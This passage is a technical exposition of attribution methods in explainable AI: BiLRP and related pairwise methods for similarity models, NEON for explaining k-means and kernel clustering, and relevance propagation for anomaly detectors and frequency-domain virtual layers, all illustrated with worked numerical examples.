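For VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ in steps from 0.5 in the early layers to 0 in the top ones, much as practitioners do for classifiers. A small positive $\gamma$ did better than zero in their digit-matching benchmark. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) used the plain rule throughout.

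### Transformer text encoders

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) applies BiLRP to text encoders such as BERT and SBERT, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. Transformers break the conservation of relevance in three places, and each needs its own propagation rule.

- *Attention.* Each layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted sum over all tokens, and the weights themselves depend on the tokens. The method holds the weights constant.
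- *Layer normalisation.* The network divides each vector by its standard deviation. The method holds this divisor constant.
- *GELU activations.* These smooth relatives of the ReLU pass relevance on in proportion to their output.

The plain rule applies to everything else. Holding the attention weights constant has the same drawback as signal-take-all in a recurrent network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that no relevance passes through the weights, so a word gets no credit for directing attention to other words.

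Vasileiou and Eberle checked conservation for SBERT on 300 samples. The totals from Hessian × Product were unrelated to the embedding values. BiLRP's totals rose linearly with the embedding values, and the biases explained the remaining gap. With 768 embedding dimensions, one sentence pair needed 1,536 passes and took about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

### Integrated Jacobians

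A rival approach builds on Integrated Gradients, with a straight line from a reference input to the actual one as the path. A survey by Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, lists it and BiLRP as the two lines of work that attribute text similarity to pairs of features. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, choose references $r$ and $r'$ and define

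$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m (x_i - r_i) \, J_{mi} \, J'_{mi'} \, (x'_{i'} - r'_{i'})$$

where $J_{mi}$ is the average of $\partial \phi_m / \partial x_i$ along the line from $r$ to $x$, and $J'$ is the same for the other input. These averages form the integrated Jacobians. The formula has the same structure as BiLRP, except that the outer product combines Integrated Gradients scores instead of LRP scores. In a ReLU network without biases, with references at zero, the gradient is constant along the line and the method reduces to Hessian × Product.

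For other references, the pair scores sum to

$$y(x, x') - y(r, x') - y(x, r') + y(r, r')$$

This equals the similarity only if the terms with a reference cancel or vanish. Möller and colleagues met this condition by subtracting the reference's embedding from all embeddings and replacing the cosine with a dot product. They then had to fine-tune the model, so the explanation is exact but applies to a changed model. Their best adjusted model ranked sentence pairs slightly less accurately than the standard version. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.859, compared with 0.876 for the standard version.

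In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) dropped the adjustment so that they could study existing image–text models. They used a black image and a row of padding tokens as references and assumed that these have a similarity of about zero with everything. If that assumption is wrong, the error can be large. For example, if an image and its caption score 0.30, each scores 0.10 with the other's reference, and the two references score 0.05 with each other, the pair scores sum to 0.15, half of the actual similarity.

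Averaging along the line also takes many gradient evaluations. For one sentence encoder, Moeller and colleagues needed 50 steps to attribute the score to layer 9 with an error of 0.005, and 1,000 steps for layer 7. For earlier layers, the error had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. They therefore attribute the score to a layer near the output, where attention has already mixed information between positions, so the vector at a word's position no longer represents only that word. Opitz and colleagues give the same warning about methods that align the final token vectors of two texts. BiLRP attributes the score to pairs of input tokens, which are easier to interpret.

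### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians is a more general method that doesn't require a model with two inputs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply Integrated Gradients to its own output, which shows how much feature $j$ affected the score of feature $i$. With a reference at zero, the result for two different features is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = x_i x_j \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha \beta \, \frac{\partial^2 f(\alpha \beta x)}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j} \, d\alpha \, d\beta$$

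All the terms, including a self-term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature, sum to the change in output from the reference. In an ordinary ReLU network the second derivatives are zero, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation. A dot product of two ReLU encoders doesn't need this smoothing for a pair with one feature from each input, because the pair's second derivative is a product of two first derivatives.

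Eberle and colleagues describe Hessian × Product as a reduction of Integrated Hessians for their family of models. The two methods rank the cross-input pairs identically but give them scores of different sizes. In the example with a similarity of 12, the second derivative is constant and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is a quarter. Counting both orders, Integrated Hessians therefore gives the four pairs 1.5, 0.5, 3 and 1, a total of 6. It assigns the other 6 to the self-terms of the four features, although no feature contributes anything if the other input is zero.

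Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) point out this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* for methods that apply an attribution to itself. Their alternative keeps feature $i$ present, masks or restores the other features in different combinations, and records how much each one changes the score of $i$. In the example, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 2, which falls to zero when the second input is masked. Feature $x'_1$ adds 1.5 to this score, and $x_1$ adds 1.5 to the score of $x'_1$. The two effects sum to 3, the correct pair term, and nothing is left to attribute to single features.

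### Pairs in image–text models

The factored form of BiLRP would also work with two different encoders, but recent methods for image–text models mostly use path integrals or masking. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians to predict where people look. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli applied their masking scheme to an image–text encoder by removing words from the caption and measuring the change in the heatmap over the image. The scheme works with any single-feature method, including a version of LRP for transformers.

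*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, a method that relies on masking alone. It hides random sets of image patches and words and records the similarity each time. It then uses least squares to fit these values with a model that has a constant, a term for each token and a term for each pair of tokens. Since the image and text encoders run separately, $m$ masked images and $m$ masked captions give $m^2$ similarity values from only $2m$ encoder runs. A parameter sets how many tokens stay visible, because heavily masked images no longer resemble the training data.

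FIxLIP works directly on the cosine and doesn't need a homogeneous network. It also scores pairs within one input, such as two words that matter only as a phrase. BiLRP doesn't score such pairs because it linearises each encoder around its input. But FIxLIP's scores are a best fit over many altered inputs and may not add up to the similarity of the original pair. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, 5,880 of which link a patch to a token. For large inputs, FIxLIP estimates scores for only a subset of pairs.

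### PAIR-X

Ecologists who track individual animals compare photographs and want to see which markings a model has matched. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) presents PAIR-X, a three-step method developed for these ecologists that uses LRP to filter a list of matches.

1. At an intermediate layer, the method pairs two locations if each is the other's closest match.
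2. LRP gives each location a relevance for the cosine similarity. The score of a match is the product of its two relevances, and the method keeps the highest-scoring matches, 20 in the published figures.
3. A further LRP pass traces each match back to the pixels, which appear in a separate colour for each match.

The match scores don't add up to the similarity. Multiplying two locations' total relevances ignores which embedding dimensions the relevance came from, so the locations can score highly for unrelated reasons. Only the first step guards against this. Two locations that both have negative relevance also get a positive score. In return, an explanation with ten matches takes about four seconds, which suits people who check thousands of photographs.

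Shrack and colleagues tested PAIR-X on 34 animal datasets and one of buildings. They measured how well the matches between two photographs fit a single geometric alignment, and compared this fit for correct and incorrect pairs that the model scored similarly. Correct pairs fit clearly better on one giraffe dataset, but they did not on dog faces, since any two dogs have eyes and noses that match. The alignment test uses all matches from the first step, before LRP filters them, so it doesn't test the relevance scores. Three giraffe experts found PAIR-X more useful than Grad-CAM++, a method that produces coarse heatmaps.

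### Reading a matrix of all pairs

Two images of 128 × 128 pixels have about 268 million pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues sum the scores over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which reduces the number of pairs to 65,536 and preserves the total score. The sum hides any cancellation within a block. In the example with $\gamma = 0$, the scores 9, −3, −6 and 2 sum to 2, although three of the four are larger in magnitude.

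A reader can select part of one input and display only its scores with the other input. Moeller and colleagues, for example, choose a phrase in the caption and plot its scores over the image. This shows which parts of the two inputs match, information that is lost when the scores are summed over the whole second input. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) shows that each row of the Integrated Hessians matrix sums to the feature's Integrated Gradients score. For BiLRP without biases, the row sums equal the result of one LRP pass that treats the other embedding as a fixed set of output weights. A reader who needs only a heatmap for each input can therefore skip the $2h$ passes.

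Another option is to draw lines between the strongest pairs. Eberle and colleagues remove small scores, cap large ones and often square the rest to set the opacity of each line. With squaring, a score at half the cap appears at a quarter of full opacity. They warn that similarity spread over many features can become invisible. Möller and colleagues measured how much the strongest pairs leave out in a sentence encoder. The top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative scores offset each other. They had to include at least 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

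Summing scores over many examples can reveal patterns that a single matrix doesn't. Vasileiou and Eberle grouped the token pairs from 1,379 sentence pairs by part of speech. When they summed the scores, noun–noun pairs ranked among the most relevant for SBERT, partly because nouns are common. Averaging the scores instead highlighted rare combinations, such as "yes" matched with "yes".

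## Rewriting clustering models as networks to explain cluster membership

Clustering sorts data into groups without using labels. K-means, one of the best-known methods, represents each group by a centre called its centroid. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the centroids stop moving. People often cluster data to understand it, but the result only shows which points belong together. A biologist who has clustered tissue samples by gene expression would also like to know which genes put a given sample in its cluster.

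K-means has no neurons for LRP to work with, so *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders et al., 2019) rewrites the model as a small neural network with the same output and then propagates relevance through it. The paper calls the rewriting neuralization and the whole procedure NEON (neuralization-propagation).

### Rewriting instead of retraining

An alternative is to train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the clustering. Earlier work on explaining clusters mostly used decision trees as surrogates. A small tree is easy to read, but it usually matches the clustering only approximately. Even a surrogate that assigns every point to the same cluster as the original model may use different features. If all the photographs in one cluster contain the same logo, the surrogate may detect the logo even though the original model relied on the objects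 shown. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a surrogate can therefore introduce or hide a Clever Hans effect, in which a model reaches a correct output through irrelevant features.

Neuralization avoids this risk because it computes the network's weights directly from the centroids. Samek and colleagues note that it needs neither retraining nor a search for a suitable architecture. In *XAI Beyond Classification*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) instead design an interpretable network that carries out k-means itself, which produces a new clustering model rather than explaining an existing one.

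Many networks can compute the same function, but not all of them suit relevance propagation. The 2022 book chapter *Explaining the Predictions of Unsupervised Learning Models*, by Montavon, Kauffmann and colleagues, therefore also requires each neuron to respond to a clear direction in the input space, so that its relevance can be divided meaningfully among the features.

### Membership as a soft minimum

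Before rewriting the model, one has to choose a number to explain. The distance to the assigned centroid is a poor choice because it ignores the other clusters. A point can be far from its own centroid and still clearly belong to the cluster, if all the other centroids are much farther away.

Kauffmann and colleagues start from a soft version of k-means, which gives each cluster a probability. With $o_k(x) = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2$ as the squared distance to centroid $\mu_k$, the probability of cluster $c$ is

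$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\beta \, o_c(x))}{\sum_k \exp(-\beta \, o_k(x))}$$

The stiffness $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability changes between clusters, and for very large $\beta$ the model becomes ordinary k-means. Probabilities level off near 1 however deep in its cluster a point lies, so the method explains the log-odds instead. Dividing $P$ by $1 - P$ cancels the shared denominator and leaves

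$$f_c(x) = \log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{1 - P(c \mid x)} = -\log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp\big(-\beta \, (o_k(x) - o_c(x))\big)$$

This is $\beta$ times a soft minimum over the rival clusters, where the soft minimum of several values $h_k$ is $-\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_k \exp(-\beta h_k)$. Each $h_k = o_k - o_c$ is a margin, the amount by which rival $k$ is farther away than $c$ in squared distance. The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ appears in both distances and cancels, so the margin is linear in $x$:

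$$h_k = w_k^\top x + b_k, \qquad w_k = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k), \qquad b_k = \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

The model is now a network with one linear layer, which computes the margins, and one soft min-pooling layer.

Suppose the centroids are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), and the point is (1, 1). Its squared distances to them are 2, 10 and 26, so it belongs to the first cluster, with margins of 8 and 24 over the other two. At $\beta = 1$, the soft minimum of the margins is almost exactly 8 and the probability of membership is 0.9997. At $\beta = 0.1$, the soft minimum falls to 6.2 because the farthest cluster now contributes noticeably, and the probability falls to 0.65.

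The revised version of the paper replaces the soft minimum with an ordinary one, $f_c = \min_{k \neq c} h_k$. This output is positive exactly when k-means assigns the point to $c$, and it requires no probabilities. In soft clustering, $\beta f_c$ is the log of the ratio between the probability of $c$ and that of the most probable other cluster. The soft minimum instead compares $c$ with all other clusters together, and adding a constant to the biases adapts it to any probability threshold, such as 90%.

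### Dividing relevance among the rivals

The backward pass first divides the output among the margins:

$$R_k = \frac{\exp(-\beta h_k)}{\sum_{k' \neq c} \exp(-\beta h_{k'})} \, f_c$$

Kauffmann and colleagues call this a min-take-most rule because the nearest competing cluster has the smallest margin and receives the most relevance. They derive it from deep Taylor decomposition, with a root point found by lowering every margin equally until the soft minimum reaches zero. Such a shift leaves the derivatives of the soft minimum unchanged and lowers its value by the same amount as each margin, so the shift needed equals the output. Each first-order term is this shift times the derivative with respect to $h_k$, which is the fraction in the rule. The terms therefore match the rule and sum to the output.

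In the revised version, $\beta$ affects only the backward pass. Kauffmann and colleagues set it to one divided by the average output over the dataset. If that average is 8 in the example, the nearer rival receives 7.05 of the 8 units and the farther one 0.95. With $\beta = 0$ each would receive 4, and with a very large $\beta$ the nearer rival would receive all 8.

Assigning all the relevance to the nearest rival centroid would make the explanation change abruptly between nearby points. The first two centroids differ only in the first feature, and the first and third only in the second. At (1, 2.3), the margins over the second and third centroids are 8 and 8.4, so the first feature would receive all the relevance. At (1, 2.4), the margins are 8 and 7.2, so the second feature would receive it all. With $\beta = 1/8$, the two features receive 4.1 and 3.9 at the first point and 3.4 and 3.8 at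 the second.

Separate heatmaps can also show the relevance that passes through each competing cluster. When Kauffmann and colleagues did this for clusters of handwritten digits, the heatmap distinguishing a "0" from "1" showed a vertical bar, and the one distinguishing it from "3" showed a stroke at the top.

### Choosing a reference point for the linear layer

The next step divides each margin's relevance among the features. The 2019 version used the plain rule and treated the bias as an extra input. In the example, the margin over the nearer rival is $-8x_1 + 16$. If that rival received all 8 units of relevance, the plain rule would give −8 to the first feature, 0 to the second and 16 to the bias.

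The negative score is misleading, because only the first feature distinguishes the two centroids, and the point's value of 1 is closer to its own centroid's 0 than to the rival's 4. The score is negative because the plain rule uses the origin as its reference. Here the origin is the cluster's own centroid, where the margin is 16, and moving from there to the point lowers the margin by 8. The plain rule therefore explains why the point is a less clear member than the centroid, not why it is a member at all. The scores also depend on the choice of origin. Adding 10 to the first feature of every point and centroid leaves the clustering unchanged but changes the plain rule's scores to −88 for the feature and 96 for the bias.

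Kauffmann and colleagues already noted this weakness in 2019. Their revised rule measures each feature from the midpoint between the two centroids, $m_k = (\mu_c + \mu_k)/2$:

$$R_i = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{(x_i - m_{ik}) \, w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} - m_{i'k}) \, w_{i'k}} \, R_k$$

The margin is zero at the midpoint, so the bias receives no relevance. Shifting the data no longer changes the relevance scores. In the example, the midpoint is (2, 0) and the first feature receives all 8 units. With both rivals included and $\beta = 1/8$, the two features receive 7.05 and 0.95.

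Kauffmann and colleagues (2022, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*) settled on this midpoint rule. Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) take the rule from that article and restate it in their stock market study, *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*.

The numerator of the midpoint rule equals $(x_i - \mu_{ik})^2 - (x_i - \mu_{ic})^2$, so it scores each feature by how much closer its value is to the cluster's own centroid than to the rival's. Computing this score doesn't require a network, and Kauffmann and colleagues use the version for the nearest rival as a baseline in their tests. For ordinary k-means, the network mainly adds a way of weighting several rivals. It is more useful when the clustering happens in a transformed space and relevance must be propagated through further layers.

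The midpoint rule also has some support from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the features can change from reference values to their actual values. Kauffmann and colleagues prove that, with two clusters, NEON gives the Shapley values when the midpoint is the reference. The min-take-most step also gives Shapley values, but only for $\beta = 0$, which isn't the setting they recommend, so the proofs don't cover the method as people use it with three or more clusters.

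The chapter by Montavon and colleagues uses another rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ik}^2 / \lVert w_k \rVert^2$. This corresponds to the nearest root point. To compare the three rules, take two clusters with centroids (0, 0) and (4, 2), and the point (1, 2), which belongs to the first cluster with a margin of 4.

| Rule | Reference point | First feature | Second feature | Bias |
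|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | −8 | −8 | 20 |
| Midpoint | (2, 1) | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| Squared weights | (1.4, 2.2) | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The point's second feature equals the rival centroid's value, so it counts against membership. Only the midpoint rule assigns negative relevance to this feature and positive relevance to the first.

Squared weights can never give a negative score for a member of the cluster, and on a boundary, where the output is zero, they give every feature a score of zero. Montavon and colleagues saw this in data on 440 customers of a wholesaler, described by their spending in six product categories. One customer lay between two clusters and received scores of about zero in every category. The midpoint rule can be more informative in such cases. At (1, 3), which is equally far from the two centroids in the table's example, it gives scores of 8 and −8, which show that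 one feature supports membership in the cluster and the other counts against it.

With the squared weights, most of the relevance for a customer well inside a cluster went to fresh products. This customer had spent 3 monetary units on them, compared with an average of 12,000 over all customers. The other members of the cluster also bought little fresh food.

### Kernel k-means

The boundary between two k-means clusters is always a straight line or a plane. Kernel k-means allows curved boundaries by comparing a point with the members of each cluster, usually through the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2)$. The distance to a cluster is then a soft minimum over the squared distances to its members, with stiffness $\gamma$.

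Kauffmann and colleagues describe two networks that compute the same membership score.

| Layer | Naive network | Improved network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squared distance to each data point | Difference of two squared distances, for each pair of a rival's point and a point of the cluster |
| 2 | Soft minimum within each cluster | Soft maximum over the cluster's own points |
| 3 | Rival's distance minus own distance | Soft minimum over the rival's points |
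| 4 | Soft minimum over rivals | Soft minimum over rivals |

The naive network has the right output, but its first layer isn't linear. A neuron that computes a squared distance responds equally in all directions around a data point, so it doesn't meet the second requirement for neuralization.

The improved network relies on an identity. Let $r_q$ be the squared distances from $x$ to a rival's points and $s_p$ those to the cluster's own points. Then

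$$\min_q r_q - \min_p s_p = \min_q \Big( \max_p \, (r_q - s_p) \Big)$$

and the same holds for soft minima and maxima. Suppose the squared distances are 10 and 13 to a rival's two points and 2 and 5 to the cluster's own. The left side is 10 − 2 = 8. On the right, the largest differences are 8 for the rival's first point and 11 for its second, and the smaller of these is again 8. Each difference is linear in $x$, just like a margin between two centroids.

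The improved network has a much larger first layer, which grows with the square of the number of points per cluster. With ten clusters of 1,000 points each, the naive network needs 10,000 distance neurons, while the improved one needs nine million linear neurons for each cluster's score. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore represent each cluster by about ten points, which reduces the nine million to 900. Neurons that barely affect the pooling layers can also be skipped.

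Relevance flows back mainly through the nearest rivals, then through the rival's points closest to $x$, and then through the cluster's own points closest to $x$. The midpoint rule then divides it among the features, this time using the midpoint between two data points as its reference. This division can become unstable when relevance reaches a pair whose difference is close to zero. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore scale that relevance down in proportion to the difference, so the scores no longer sum exactly to the output.

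The network in the paper's 2019 version corrects for how spread out each cluster is and reproduces kernel k-means exactly when the centroids have unit length in the kernel's feature space. The network in the revised version omits this correction, so its boundaries match those of kernel k-means only if all clusters are about equally spread out.

### Deep clustering

Images are usually clustered by the activations of a neural network, since distances between raw pixels mean little. If $a = \Phi(x)$ are the activations, the margins become $h_k = w_k^\top a + b_k$, and the two clustering layers are placed on top of the network. Relevance passes through these layers and then back to the pixels under the usual rules, such as the gamma rule in convolutional layers. Some deep clustering models, including the image model SCAN, choose the cluster whose centroid has the largest dot product with $a$.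 The margins are then $(\mu_c - \mu_k)^\top a$, without a bias. Models that base their probabilities on Student's t-distribution have no equivalent network of this kind, although they approach ordinary k-means when the clusters are far apart.

The midpoint rule may assign relevance to a neuron with zero activation, because the absence of a feature can be evidence for a cluster. This can be a problem, since an inactive neuron has no pattern in the image to attach its relevance to. Montavon and colleagues therefore return to the plain rule for the activations, propagating only the part of the relevance that comes from $w_k^\top a$ and dropping the rest, including the bias's share.

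In the earlier example, this would again drop the decisive part of the explanation. Montavon and colleagues reduce the problem by rescaling all centroids to the same length, which makes every bias zero. The explanation then loses nothing for the nearest rival. However, rescaling can move the boundaries between clusters, so the explanation may no longer exactly describe the original clustering.

Explaining text clusters takes one more step, because readers can't interpret the individual dimensions of a word vector. If a document's vector is the average of its word vectors, the averaging is linear, so it can be merged with the first layer of the clustering network. Each word then gets a single score, as in a recurrent network. Kauffmann and colleagues used these scores to explain clusters of newsgroup messages.

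### Other clustering methods

DBSCAN joins points in dense regions, hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the closest groups, and spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix. For popular methods like these, which don't assign points by their distance to a centroid, Kauffmann and colleagues suggest keeping the four-layer kernel network and tuning its parameters until it reproduces the cluster boundaries. They propose the same for clusters that experts have corrected by hand.

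The tuned network is again a surrogate. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is safer than a generic classifier because these clustering methods also compare distances between points, so the network needs little adjustment and is less likely to learn a different strategy. The argument is reasonable, but the network is no longer exactly equivalent to the clustering model. They still list spectral clustering and linkage clustering, a family of hierarchical methods, as extensions for future work.

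Wand and colleagues instead changed the clustering method so that they could apply NEON. They described each trading day between 1992 and 2012 by 45 correlations between sectors of the US stock market and wanted to know which correlations defined the market's typical states. Earlier studies had found eight states with a hierarchical form of k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two. Wand and colleagues used ordinary k-means with eight clusters and obtained broadly similar states.

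A few days with extreme scores distorted the averages, so they summarised the thousands of daily explanations by counting how often each correlation ranked first within a state. They then trained a neural network on only the top correlation for each state, eight in total. It predicted the state correctly on 89.5% of days, and networks trained on eight randomly chosen other correlations did noticeably worse. The selected correlations are therefore informative about the states, though this doesn't test whether the explanation for any single day is right.

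Wand and colleagues also suggest applying NEON to each split of a hierarchical k-means clustering. Each split would compare a cluster with only one other, so the min-pooling layer would disappear and $\beta$ would no longer matter.

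## Explaining anomaly scores and distances between datasets

An anomaly detector learns from normal examples and gives a high score to any new point that doesn't resemble them. Companies use these detectors to spot network intrusions or faulty products, and the people who respond to an alarm will want to know which features caused it. The score depends on how far the point is from the normal examples, not on a comparison between clusters as in k-means, so the network that explains it has to work with distances rather than linear margins.

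Two common detectors share a formula. Kernel density estimation adds up the similarity of a point to every training example, as measured by a function called a kernel. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) keeps only a subset of the examples, its support vectors $u_j$, and gives them weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1:

$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j \, k(\lVert x - u_j \rVert)$$

The kernel $k$ is large for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones, so typical points have a high $g$ and anomalies a low one.

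### Any example or all examples

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, found that normal and anomalous points need different networks. A point is normal if *any* known example resembles it, so the natural network takes a maximum over similarities, or a soft version of it such as the sum in $g$. A point is anomalous only if *all* known examples are far away, so the natural network takes a minimum over distances. A similarity network for anomalies would need a separate template for every way of being abnormal.

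Normal and anomalous points also need different explanations. For a normal point, the relevance of a support vector is its term in the sum, and this relevance is not propagated further to the input features. If the point coincides with a support vector, the similarity is at its peak and falls equally in every direction, so no feature stands out. For an anomaly far from the data, the support vectors all look much alike, and the useful information is the direction in which the point deviates.

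The paper sets two conditions for a measure of outlierness $o(x)$:

1. It is never negative.
2. Far from the data, it grows like a power of the distance: $o(tx) / \lVert tx \rVert^q$ approaches a positive constant as $t$ grows, for some $q \geq 1$.

A density fails the second condition because it falls to zero as distance grows. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$ and a single example, the density at distances of 2, 4 and 8 is about 0.14, 0.0003 and $10^{-14}$. The negative logarithm turns these values into 2, 8 and 32, which grow with the square of the distance. The negative logarithm also meets the first condition, since the density $g$ is at most 1. The same holds for all kernels of the form $\exp(-d^q / q\sigma^q)$, where $\sigma$ sets the width.

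The Student kernel, $1/(a + d^q)$, decays more slowly with distance. Its negative logarithm would grow only logarithmically, so Kauffmann and colleagues use the reciprocal of $g$, multiplied by the number of support vectors. They reject the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with a fitted covariance matrix because the covariance replaces the ordinary distance between inputs with one that depends on the training data.

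### From the score to examples, then to features

For the Gaussian kernel, the outlierness $-\log g(x)$ is the output of a two-layer network:

$$h_j = \frac{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log \alpha_j, \qquad o = -\log \sum_j \exp(-h_j)$$

The second layer is a soft minimum, so relevance passes through it by the min-take-most rule used for clusters. Each support vector receives $R_j = p_j \, o$, where $p_j$ is $\exp(-h_j)$ divided by the sum of these terms. The second step divides this among the features in proportion to their squared differences:

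$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - u_{ij})^2}{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2} \, \big(R_j - D_j^+\big)$$

The derivation treats $p_j$ and similar factors as constant, which makes $R_j$ a multiple of the squared distance plus a constant $D_j$. It then applies Integrated Gradients. If $D_j$ is positive, some relevance would remain even if the point coincided with the support vector. No feature can account for that relevance, so the rule drops it.

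For the point (3, 1) and the known examples (0, 0) and (3, 5), with equal weights of ½ and the kernel $\exp(-d^2)$, the squared distances are 10 and 16. The weights add $\log 2 = 0.69$ to each, and the output is 10.69. The nearer example receives 10.66 of this and the farther one 0.03. The second step drops the 0.69 that came from the nearer example's weight, which leaves just under 10. The point differs from the nearer example by 3 in the first feature and 1 in the second, so this splits into about 9 and 1. The features therefore account for about 10 of the 10.69, and relevance isn't fully conserved.

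The kernel's width can change the explanation considerably. With $\exp(-0.1\,d^2)$, the nearer example's share falls from 99.8% to 65%. The farther example differs from the point only in the second feature, so the two features now receive nearly equal relevance, 0.58 and 0.51.

In high dimensions, even a narrow kernel may not single out the nearest examples, because the distances from a point to all the examples become similar, as Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*. The soft minimum then behaves like an average, and the kernel density score approaches the squared distance to the mean of the data, plus a constant.

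The same paper extends the method to two kinds of deep anomaly detector. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs an input, and its score is the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction. The explanation treats the reconstruction as constant, so it ignores how the input affects the reconstruction. A deep one-class model scores a point by the squared length of its feature vector, and ordinary LRP rules carry relevance from the features back to the input.

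### Comparison with simpler explanations

Sensitivity analysis scores each feature by the squared derivative of the output. When two equally weighted examples lie far apart, the outlierness along the line between them peaks at the midpoint. All the derivatives are zero there, so the method gives every feature a score of zero, even though the midpoint is a clear anomaly.

Another simple explanation uses the squared differences from the nearest support vector, which are exactly 9 and 1 in the worked example. But the explanation changes abruptly when a different support vector becomes the nearest, as with rival clusters.

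Kauffmann and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained one-class SVMs on 30,000 patches of 7 × 7 pixels and added up the outlierness of an image's patches to score each image. To test the explanations, they set each pixel's differences from all support vectors to zero, starting with the most relevant pixel, and measured how quickly the score fell. They didn't use the usual deletion test because blacking out a pixel can make an image more abnormal.

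For the kernels in the main comparison, it fell fastest with their method, then with the nearest-neighbour explanation, then with sensitivity analysis. With additional exponential kernels, the lead over the nearest-neighbour explanation nearly disappeared, as one would expect if a single support vector receives almost all the relevance. The test also favours explanations based on differences from support vectors, because it removes those differences.

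In another test, the correct explanation was known. The normal images had a particular handwritten digit on the left and a blank panel on the right. When the researchers added a digit on the right, the relevance appeared there, and when they also replaced the left digit with a different one, it appeared on both sides. A Gaussian model with a separate variance for each pixel largely missed the wrong digit on the left.

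Because the rule uses squared differences, no feature can receive negative relevance, and missing features can count as abnormal. In a model of polite discussion comments, common words missing from a comment, such as "the", received relevance. The most relevant word in one insulting comment was an ironic "fantastic", which scored highly only because neutral comments rarely contain it.

### Restating an explanation in frequencies

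A single pixel, or a single moment in a recording, may mean little to a reader. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) therefore places two extra layers before the model. The first converts the input to another representation, such as the frequencies of a sound, and the second converts it back. The model receives the same input and needs no retraining, but relevance can pass back one step further, to the frequencies.

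If the second layer computes $x_n = \sum_k T_{nk} \, y_k$ from the frequency components $y_k$, the plain rule gives

$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{T_{nk} \, y_k}{x_n} \, R_n$$

For each moment $n$ the shares sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. The extra step needs only the existing relevance scores, not another pass through the model.

Vielhaben and colleagues trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies a signal contained. They scored explanations by the share of positive relevance that fell on those frequencies. LRP scored 0.94 and sensitivity analysis 0.51, and these scores fell to 0.80 and 0.46 with strong noise. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did as well as LRP because the network was nearly linear, so the result supports the virtual layer more than any particular attribution method.

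A version that divides the signal into short windows also shows when each frequency matters, but it separates frequencies less sharply. With windows a tenth as long as the signal, LRP's score fell to 0.36, below that of sensitivity analysis.

The frequency view can reveal shortcuts that are hard to see in the time view. The researchers added low-frequency noise to all recordings of a spoken "zero" and trained a classifier on them. The classifier then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. Relevance was spread fairly evenly over time but concentrated at frequencies below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

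Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, adapted virtual layers to anomaly detectors, and used them to study industrial inspection. They express the difference $\Delta = x - u_j$ in terms of perpendicular patterns $v_k$ of unit length, from coarse to fine. The squared distance then splits exactly into terms for each pixel $i$ and pattern $k$:

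$$\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,k} \Delta_i \, v_{ki} \, (v_k^\top \Delta)$$

For the nearer example above, $\Delta$ is (3, 1). If its two features are neighbouring pixels, the coarse pattern is their common brightness and the fine pattern is their contrast.

| | Common brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

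The rows give the original explanation and the columns give the new one. Individual entries can be negative, but the sums for pixels and for patterns cannot be.

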